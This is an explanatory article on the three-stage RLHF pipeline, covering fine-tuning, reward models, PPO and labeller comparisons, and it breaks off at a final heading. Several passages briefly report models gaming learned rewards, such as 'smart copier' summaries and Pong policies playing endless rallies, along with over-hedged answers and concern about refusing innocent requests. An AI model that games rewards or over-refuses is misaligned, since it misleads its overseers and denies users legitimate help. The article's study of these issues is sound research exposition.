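# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the three-stage pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation

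## What the three stages are and where they came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. In its standard form, the method has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers people have written. In reward modelling, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In policy optimisation, the first model generates answers to further prompts, and training shifts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

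Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this three-stage form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Most of the parts were several years old by then, and the oldest came from work on simulated robots and video games.

### What a base model does with an instruction

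A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, has 50,257 entries (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Given some text, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the text ends. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's full output is the response. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, usually on a very large body of text from the internet.

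Training a language model to continue text does not include training it to do what the text asks. One prompt that Ouyang and colleagues print defines "serendipity" and then tells the reader to use it in a sentence. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), produced three more definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same instruction, but no such sentence. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it added more questions, including how to get away with murder. It responded to a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog with three more story assignments in French. When a prompt asked for a shopping list and then gave a recipe for stuffed zucchini, GPT-3 continued the recipe with the baking time.

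These are reasonable continuations. A vocabulary exercise on a web page often has another below it, and a recipe goes from sprinkling the cheese to putting the dish in the oven. Training had scored GPT-3 only on how well it predicted such text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called next-word prediction "very different" from doing the task a user wants. The example in the press at the time was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same kind.

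A base model does sometimes answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues chose some of their prompts to show a contrast, although they did not choose among the outputs. For a question about a piece of code, the printed GPT-3 output is a set of multiple-choice options, but they report that GPT-3 does answer about half the time. A news article followed by three numbered questions got three numbered answers. The base model is unreliable because it performs the task only when the prompt makes the answer the likely next text, so users had to learn to write such prompts.

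OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offers one way to think of the three stages, as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion operations a second. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI reasons that the procedure can teach the model little that is new because it uses less than 2% as much computation as the original training. This inference is based on the computation used in 2022, and it would be weaker for any recipe that used far more on the three stages.

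### Policy, reward and KL divergence

The terms used in the third stage come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number for the result, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The number is called the reward, and the rule the system uses to pick actions is called the policy.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt. Training the policy moves probability from some responses to others.

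Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a model's output probabilities from their starting values. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 before training. After training, A has a probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1. The natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these two values, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if the probabilities had not changed, and 0.69 if the model now always gave A. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare response common. If A had started at 0.01 and risen to 0.9, it would be 3.82 nats.

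Developers use the measure to limit how far the policy moves from the original model. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy departs from it. This KL penalty, as Ziegler and colleagues explain, keeps the policy from producing kinds of text for which the learned reward is no longer meaningful, and it also preserves some variety in the responses.

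### One prompt through the three stages

The pipeline relies on paid workers, called labellers, for two kinds of data. They write demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response to imitate, and they make comparisons, each a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used the following data and starting points.

| Stage | What goes in | Where training starts | What comes out |
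|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations | GPT-3 | The SFT model |
| Reward modelling | Rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts | An SFT model without its last layer | The reward model |
| Policy optimisation | About 31,000 prompts with no human labels | The SFT model | InstructGPT |

In stage one, a labeller answered the serendipity prompt with a single sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. GPT-3 then received the same next-token training as before, but on text in which a fitting response follows each prompt. After thousands of such pairs, the likely continuation of an instruction is an attempt to carry it out. The later stages need this starting point because there would be little use in asking people to rank three lists of unanswered exercises.

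In stage two, the SFT model produces several responses to one prompt. The responses differ because the program draws tokens at random. One might use the word well in a short sentence, another might use it wrongly, and a third might only repeat the definition. A labeller ranks between four and nine responses, and each pair in the ranking counts as a comparison. The reward model learns from these comparisons. It starts as an SFT model, but its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the response the labeller preferred tends to get the higher number. The SFT model that produced the responses does not change during this stage.

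People can often tell which of two responses is better even when they could not easily have written the better one, and comparisons capture that knowledge. Comparisons also carry information that demonstrations leave out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that next-token training on human examples does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good.

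The only human input stage three needs is prompts. (Ouyang and colleagues took these only from OpenAI's customers, so the serendipity prompt, which a labeller wrote, stands in here for a customer's.) The SFT model is used both as the policy that training will change and as the frozen reference model. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the KL penalty is subtracted from this score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with a high net score more probable. PPO also needs a network that estimates how much reward to expect, which Ouyang and colleagues initialise from the reward model. Over many rounds, this process lets the model improve on its own outputs, including responses that no person has read.

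The InstructGPT response to the serendipity prompt restates the definition, then describes a woman named Lori who moves to a new city and finds a marketing job by chance. Unlike the GPT-3 output, it attempts the task. It is wordier than the labeller's one sentence, so the finished model does not simply reproduce its demonstrations.

The pipeline needs a reward model because the reinforcement learning stage uses far more responses than people can score directly. In their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million responses through this stage, while their largest set of human judgements came to about 60,000. The reward model learns from the limited set of judgements and scores the responses that people haven't.

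### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Historically, the second and third stages came first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. Reinforcement learning already did well on such problems when a programmer could write down the reward, such as a game's score, but for many tasks nobody can. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which announced this joint work with the safety team of the London laboratory DeepMind, adds that a goal function that is even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. Instead of writing a reward function, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy against the reward model.

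In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, and nobody can demonstrate one in such a robot's body, but anyone can recognise one. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought performance close to that of training on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system failed to clear the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than a comparable system trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. DeepMind (2017) stressed that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, although the researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves.

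As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, systems had learned from comparisons before 2017. Those systems worked on small problems, some with hand-coded task features. The 2017 work extended the method to deep neural networks and much more complicated behaviour, with people judging less than 1% of what the system did. It had no supervised fine-tuning stage, and the policy began by moving at random.

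Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language two years later. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so their policy could write fluent text before it received any human feedback, and they used the KL penalty to keep it fluent. In one set of tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive or vividly descriptive style. It needed only about 5,000 comparisons for people to prefer its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

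Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some labellers may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The models learned what the labellers rewarded, which was different from what the researchers wanted.

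Stiennon and colleagues tried to close that gap, again using summaries, this time of Reddit posts. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The policy now started from supervised fine-tuning on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which completed the three-stage sequence.

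People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only the supervised training, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, since the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version was still preferred to the human summaries roughly 65% of the time.

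InstructGPT extended the three stages from summarisation to nearly any task that a customer might type. Summarisation made up 4.2% of the prompts on which Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model. Almost half asked for open-ended writing, and the rest included questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and classification. No existing set of demonstrations covered this range, so about 40 contracted labellers wrote them. The labellers also had to write the first prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which handled them badly. OpenAI trained an early model on those prompts, offered it to customers in January 2021, and collected the instructions that they typed into it. A year later the InstructGPT models became the default on its paid service. By then, labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter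 GPT-3. OpenAI notes that the versions it sold used the same human data but a slightly different training method from the published one.

ChatGPT followed later in 2022 and changed the format of the data more than the procedure. OpenAI (2022) describes using the same methods as for InstructGPT on a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series. Instead of writing single responses to single prompts, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. To collect comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them.

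### Why the second and third stages repeat

Ouyang and colleagues write that stages two and three "can be iterated continuously", although diagrams of the pipeline show it running once, from demonstrations to finished assistant. In each repetition, labellers compare responses from the newest policy, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and a new policy trains against that reward model.

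It was clear from the start that stages two and three might need repeating, because the reward model learns from responses collected before stage three changes what the policy produces. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, some policies for the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Collecting fresh comparisons during training prevented this. Ziegler and colleagues tested both approaches on Reddit summaries, and labellers preferred the policy trained with continually refreshed comparisons 71% of the time. Fresh comparisons made no difference for the simpler style tasks, which suggests that repetition matters more when the policy has to change more from its starting point.

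Continual refreshing is hard to organise because training has to wait for people to label new responses. Stiennon and colleagues moved to large batches, alternating rounds of labelling with rounds of training on everything collected so far, and changed their procedures along the way instead of following a fixed cycle. InstructGPT involved little iteration. Most of its comparisons were of responses from supervised models, and some were of responses from models already trained with PPO. For ChatGPT, OpenAI reports "several iterations".

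## Stage one: fine-tuning on written demonstrations

In stage one, developers train the base model on next-token prediction as before, but change mainly the text. The result therefore depends mostly on which prompts they include, who writes the responses, and which tokens count towards the loss (the number that training reduces).

### Prompts, demonstrations and the chat template

InstructGPT's training set held 12,725 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers wrote the prompts for 11,295 of them and customers supplied the other 1,430 prompts. Some of the labellers' prompts were plain tasks they chose themselves, and some were based on uses that applicants for access to GPT-3 had described. Others were few-shot prompts, which give an instruction and several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative, before the case to be answered. Each worked example could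 take a turn as the case to answer while the rest stayed in the prompt, so one instruction could yield many demonstrations, and the set contained fewer than 12,725 separate tasks.

Most of the demonstrations were short. Responses averaged 38 tokens for the labellers' own prompts and 88 tokens for customers' prompts. The labellers' prompts were much longer than their responses, averaging 437 tokens. Labellers had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluations.

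A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so developers need a fixed way to show where the prompt ends and the response begins. They use a chat template, which wraps each message in special marker tokens and labels it with a role. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) lists the three traditional roles. The system role is for background instructions that the user does not see, such as the date or a tone to adopt. The user role is for the person's messages, and the assistant role for the model's replies.

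When someone uses the finished model, a program fills in the template up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model generates from there until it produces the marker that closes the turn. In the fine-tuning data, a response always follows the opening marker, so the model is likely to generate a response after it. Stages two and three use the same template.

### The loss on the response tokens

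The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the written response. For each token of the response, the model gives a probability, based on the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the response. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for the response is the average over its T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | prompt, tokens 1 to t−1)

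If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, with a mean of 0.84. The second token contributes most because the model gave it the lowest probability. If an update raised that probability to 0.4, the token's loss would fall to 0.92 and the mean to 0.61. The combined probability of the alternatives would fall by the same amount, since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1.

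The prompt's tokens go into the model but do not count towards the loss, a practice called masking. The model has to answer users, and it gains little from learning to predict what they type. With prompts and responses as long as those the InstructGPT labellers wrote, about 92% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the prompts. For a conversation of several turns, according to Lambert, developers commonly count either the last assistant turn alone or every assistant turn, and mask the rest.

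Other settings differ from pre-training mainly in scale. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, is usually 10 to 100 times smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it peaked at 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in fine-tuning. Each update also uses far fewer tokens. Lambert explains that these smaller batches help the model fit a narrow dataset while keeping its general abilities.

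### When to stop

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The validation loss, measured on demonstrations kept out of training, got worse after one epoch. This normally signals overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. But the reward model's scores for the responses continued to improve, and so did human ratings. The researchers therefore chose which version of each SFT model to keep by its score from the reward model, which is trained in stage two.

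A likely reason for the disagreement is that validation loss measures the probability of one particular wording. As training continues, a model assigns more probability to its own phrasing. If the probability of a held-out writer's word drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises by 1.39, even if the model's own word is just as good.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw the same pattern in a 65-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity on held-out text rose during training, while ChatGPT graded its responses more highly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss (2.3 in the three-token example). The team chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 test prompts. Perplexity may be more useful for choosing a dataset than for deciding when to stop training. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments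 Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity predicted how well fine-tuning worked, often better than surface similarity between the training data and the test did.

Ouyang and colleagues began stage three of InstructGPT with models they had fine-tuned separately from the 16-epoch models, for two epochs and with 10% pre-training data mixed in. They had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pre-training data. These choices had little effect on the final result, except that the 10% mixture stood out in human ratings after reinforcement learning. The two-epoch models also served as the reference models for the KL penalty.

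### Why this stage comes first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces. In InstructGPT's third stage, the policy produced about 256,000 responses to 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. If a base model attempted the task only once in a thousand responses, the run would, at that rate, yield about 256 attempts to learn from, nearly all on different prompts. A fine-tuned model attempts the task nearly every time, so the reward can distinguish better attempts from worse ones from the start.

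GPT-3 was seldom that unhelpful. Fine-tuning saves computation on prompts it already answered fairly often, and matters most on prompts it rarely tried to answer. Developers also use a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, so the KL penalty doesn't count the large initial shift from continuing text to answering questions.

The comparisons in stage two also need plausible responses. If only one of four responses attempts the task, the reward model learns little except that attempting it is better than not attempting it. Four reasonable attempts let labellers express the finer preferences, about accuracy, length or tone, that the reward model has to learn.

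Fine-tuning also teaches the model to end its responses. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, the reader fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and then stops, which gives a person or a reward model a complete response to judge.

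This preparation may not need much data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for an OLMo 2 model of the same size, a small amount of training on the form of an answer was enough for reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning afterwards. Some later recipes skip the stage, usually for problems with checkable answers.

### What imitation leaves out

Cross-entropy compares the model with one written response, although most prompts have many good ones. Suppose a demonstration answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris". The model gives that token a probability of 0.3 and gives 0.6 to "The", which would begin "The capital of France is Paris". The loss on the token is 1.20, and training makes that second correct answer less likely. The loss would be the same if the 0.6 had gone to "Lyon", so a single update treats a different wording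 of the right answer like a wrong answer. This effect partly averages out over thousands of demonstrations, because writers begin their answers in different ways.

Demonstrations also don't show the model what to avoid. Lambert contrasts fine-tuning, which adjusts the model one token at a time towards a specific text, with training on human preferences, which uses judgements of whole responses and includes negative feedback. In fine-tuning, the model also always predicts the next token from the writer's preceding words, but in use it continues from its own. If it makes an early mistake, it may have seen no demonstration of how to recover.

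The people who write the demonstrations set the target for fine-tuning, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match their habits, good and bad. A fine-tuned model can still do better than a given writer, since it draws on what the base model learned, but the loss is no lower when it does. Raising the target means finding better writers or giving them more time. Zhou and colleagues, who wrote 200 of their own training responses, describe the mental effort as significant and hard to scale up.

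### Facts the base model lacks

Imitation can also lead a model to assert things it has no basis for. A labeller who knows the birthplace of a minor politician might write it into a demonstration. If the base model never learned the birthplace, it can lower its loss by memorising it or by becoming more likely to name a plausible town. Several researchers, including John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, suggested that learning to guess in this way causes hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

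In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions and one of Google's PaLM 2 base models. They asked the base model each question 170 times, using different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

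The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point where accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 epochs, it had memorised the whole dataset. With half the examples unknown, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. A dataset made up entirely of unknown facts did much more damage, reducing accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions the base model had answered correctly every time. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data.

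Gekhman and colleagues found three remedies that InstructGPT's developers could have used: stopping training early, removing the unknown examples, or replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know". With the "I don't know" answers, the model answered between 56% and 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long it trained. InstructGPT's 16 epochs fall between the experiment's two stopping points, but the models and data differ too much for these figures to apply to InstructGPT.

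Later work has reproduced the effect in newer models but disputed its cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on facts the model had already learned first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the new facts.

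If the cause were a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge, any unknown fact should do similar harm. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts about realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and about random strings of characters. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with their number, but the random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations.

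That is good evidence about forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model had previously got right. The habit of guessing could still matter for questions the base model could never answer. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar examples in their training data.

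Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation. They fine-tuned the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the copy's. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in stage three. Standard fine-tuning did less damage on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level any run reached, but only 2.6 points below the base model's. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and the responses also received slightly better ratings.

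Short questions are a simplified test, since real demonstrations mix many claims in one response. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 prompts and longer responses written by volunteers, split the responses into separate claims, and questioned the base model, Qwen 3 4B, about each claim in several ways. Before fine-tuning, they removed any claim the model could not recall consistently.

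After ordinary fine-tuning, the evidence supported only 36.0% of the claims in biographies the model wrote. After fine-tuning on responses edited to fit the base model's knowledge, it supported 56.2%. Much of this improvement came from the model answering less often. It declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the number of supported claims fell by about half. An existing editing method, which removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability, raised the supported share to 45.1% with almost no refusals and almost no loss of supported claims.

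### How many demonstrations are enough

If fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, perhaps it needs to teach only the form of an answer. In their superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment, their term for the later training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. OpenAI expressed much the same view when it described InstructGPT as "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do.

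Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles, mostly by filtering for quality and style, but picked the Reddit stories by hand. They wrote responses to another 200 prompts in a uniform tone and took the last 50 examples from an existing collection of tasks. They did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning.

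Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, ChatGPT graded responses on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve the grades, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 training examples increased the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

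These are strong results for so little data, but the percentages against other models include ties, and GPT-4 gave a better response than LIMA in most comparisons. LIMA also gave an unsafe response to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. The most important limitation is that the comparisons measure people's preferences, which can depend heavily on the form of a response.

Lambert objects to the hypothesis. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on tests of chat quality, but he argues that those gains do not always carry over to harder abilities, which is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. He also points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, a change he considers far from superficial.

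Lambert's reinforcement learning example shows that later training can do a great deal, but not that more demonstrations would. According to *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that style and formatting stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered when the format stayed the same. Fine-tuning on facts the base model recalled only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always recalled. The first set improved the model's use of knowledge it already had.

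Supporters can answer that none of this requires new knowledge. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites analyses in which fine-tuning mainly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens. Whether better use of existing knowledge counts against the hypothesis depends on what "capabilities" means, and Zhou and colleagues did not define the word. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises this omission and notes that critics, including Lambert, take the word to imply that performance should level off after very little training. On that reading, the hypothesis holds reasonably well for the style of a chat response but fails for reasoning.

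Lambert's view is closer to the hypothesis than his criticism suggests. He describes post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pre-training, as largely drawing out potential already in the base model. He expects this to hold for light training recipes but not for those that use the most computation.

### Where the demonstrations come from now

Open projects have come to use more data and fewer human writers. According to Lambert, human-written sets as small as No Robots gave the best results available soon after ChatGPT's release. Other open projects, such as Alpaca, started with a few human examples and used a language model to generate many more. By 2026 Lambert advised that large sets of model-written responses work best on most tasks, and that about a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for excellent results in the later stages. More prompts can still help, but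 the returns diminish quickly. He recommends prompts that resemble the intended use, and considers the quality of the responses most important because the model learns to produce similar ones. Some errors in the responses are tolerable if further training follows.

A million prompts is nearly 80 times InstructGPT's total, and paying people to write that many careful responses would be hard. Current datasets also have to cover mathematics and code, for which LIMA's thousand examples are little help. Lambert still considers small, focused datasets effective when the aim is only to improve chat.

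Fine-tuning on model-written responses uses the same loss, with the same limits. The student model copies the errors of the model that wrote the responses along with its strengths. A stronger model can also include facts that a smaller student never learned, just as a labeller can. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the much larger dataset from Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert cites in favour of synthetic data. Evidence supported 34.4% of the claims in the biographies it then wrote, slightly less than the 36.0% after fine-tuning on a few thousand volunteer-written responses.

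## Collecting human comparisons

The reward model learns human preferences from labellers' judgements of responses, so what it learns depends on how developers word the task, choose labellers and handle disagreements between them.

### The labeller's task

Ouyang and colleagues show the web page on which labellers judged responses for InstructGPT, such as summaries of a news article. The labeller reads each response separately, rates its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether it fails to follow the instruction, contains violent content or gives harmful advice. The labeller then sees all the responses together and ranks them from best to worst, with ties allowed for responses of similar quality. The reward model is trained only on these rankings.

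Labellers follow written instructions on what makes one response better than another. In the excerpt OpenAI published, which comes from the final evaluations, the criteria are helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response rejects the premise instead of saying that the reasons are unclear. In borderline cases, labellers had to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help. OpenAI revised the instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent.

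Small details in the labelling instructions can affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", or willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the ball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led labellers to favour hedged responses, and that the reward model learned this preference.

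### Why labellers compare instead of scoring

Scoring each response separately is also easier than writing one, but people use scales differently. One labeller might give two responses 6 and 5, while another gives a different pair 4 and 2. A model trained on the raw scores would learn that the first labeller's worse response is better than the second labeller's better one, even if the second labeller is just stricter. Comparisons avoid this problem because they use only the order within each pair, though they seem to carry less information than scores.

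Labellers from different companies may also use the same scale differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Nvidia, for which labellers marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Judgements from one company's labellers clustered around "better", while those from another's clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their labellers differently, although the second group also had easier prompts.

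Survey research gives comparisons only moderate support. According to the studies reviewed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), rankings and ratings capture overall preferences about equally well but pick up different aspects of them. Forced choices separate the options more clearly and produce fewer extreme scores. Lambert says the usual compromise is to train on rankings and keep any ratings as additional information.

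A bare comparison doesn't show how much better one response is, why the labeller chose it, or whether either response was any good. A pair in which one response gives a dangerous drug dose gets the same label as a pair that differs by one awkward phrase. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons Meta collected for its chat model, though the labeller still had to prefer one.

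Developers can ask for this missing information, but they often discard it. In 2022, Anthropic's labellers rated the strength of their preferences on an eight-point scale. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. But Meta used preference strength when training its reward models. Wang and colleagues also asked each labeller for a written reason of 10 to 50 words.

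### Pairs, rankings and ties

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses gave between 6 and 36 comparisons each. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings to collect comparisons faster, since the labeller reads the prompt only once. Across 33,000 prompts, the rankings would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

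The pairs carry less information than their number suggests. If a labeller places A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. If the labeller misreads one response out of nine, the mistake can affect all eight pairs that include it.

Meta's labellers wrote the prompts themselves and chose between two responses to each. Meta limited the choice to two because it wanted the widest possible variety of prompts. A labeller could read eight responses and cover four prompts, instead of comparing all eight for a single prompt. The company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

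The two responses also need to differ enough for the choice to be informative. Meta took the responses from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and, before each new round of training, gathered some on responses from the latest version. Lambert also recommends using responses from the current family of models, but says that the need for this is not well documented. A public dataset cannot match every model that developers might train with it. Wang and colleagues used responses from 17 models.

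Ties are usually left out of training. OpenAI encouraged labellers to mark them and then dropped them. Meta required a choice but let labellers rate the chosen response "negligibly better" or say they were unsure. A tie indicates that the two responses should get similar scores, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences rarely include indifference, because it seems uninformative. Without ties, a reward model has to learn which responses should score similarly from pairs on which labellers were divided.

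### Which quality comes first

The three qualities conflict when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first in the comparisons, as in the demonstrations. Putting harmlessness first would have rewarded refusals, and OpenAI was not ready to decide when the model should refuse. The acceptable level of risk varies between applications, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

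OpenAI ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks in the final evaluations. Labellers could still favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT's greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

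Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines, instead of setting a single order of priority. Labellers could then prefer detailed bomb-making instructions for helpfulness and reject them for safety, without weighing one quality against the other. Meta still had to decide how to combine the two scores.

### Who does the judging

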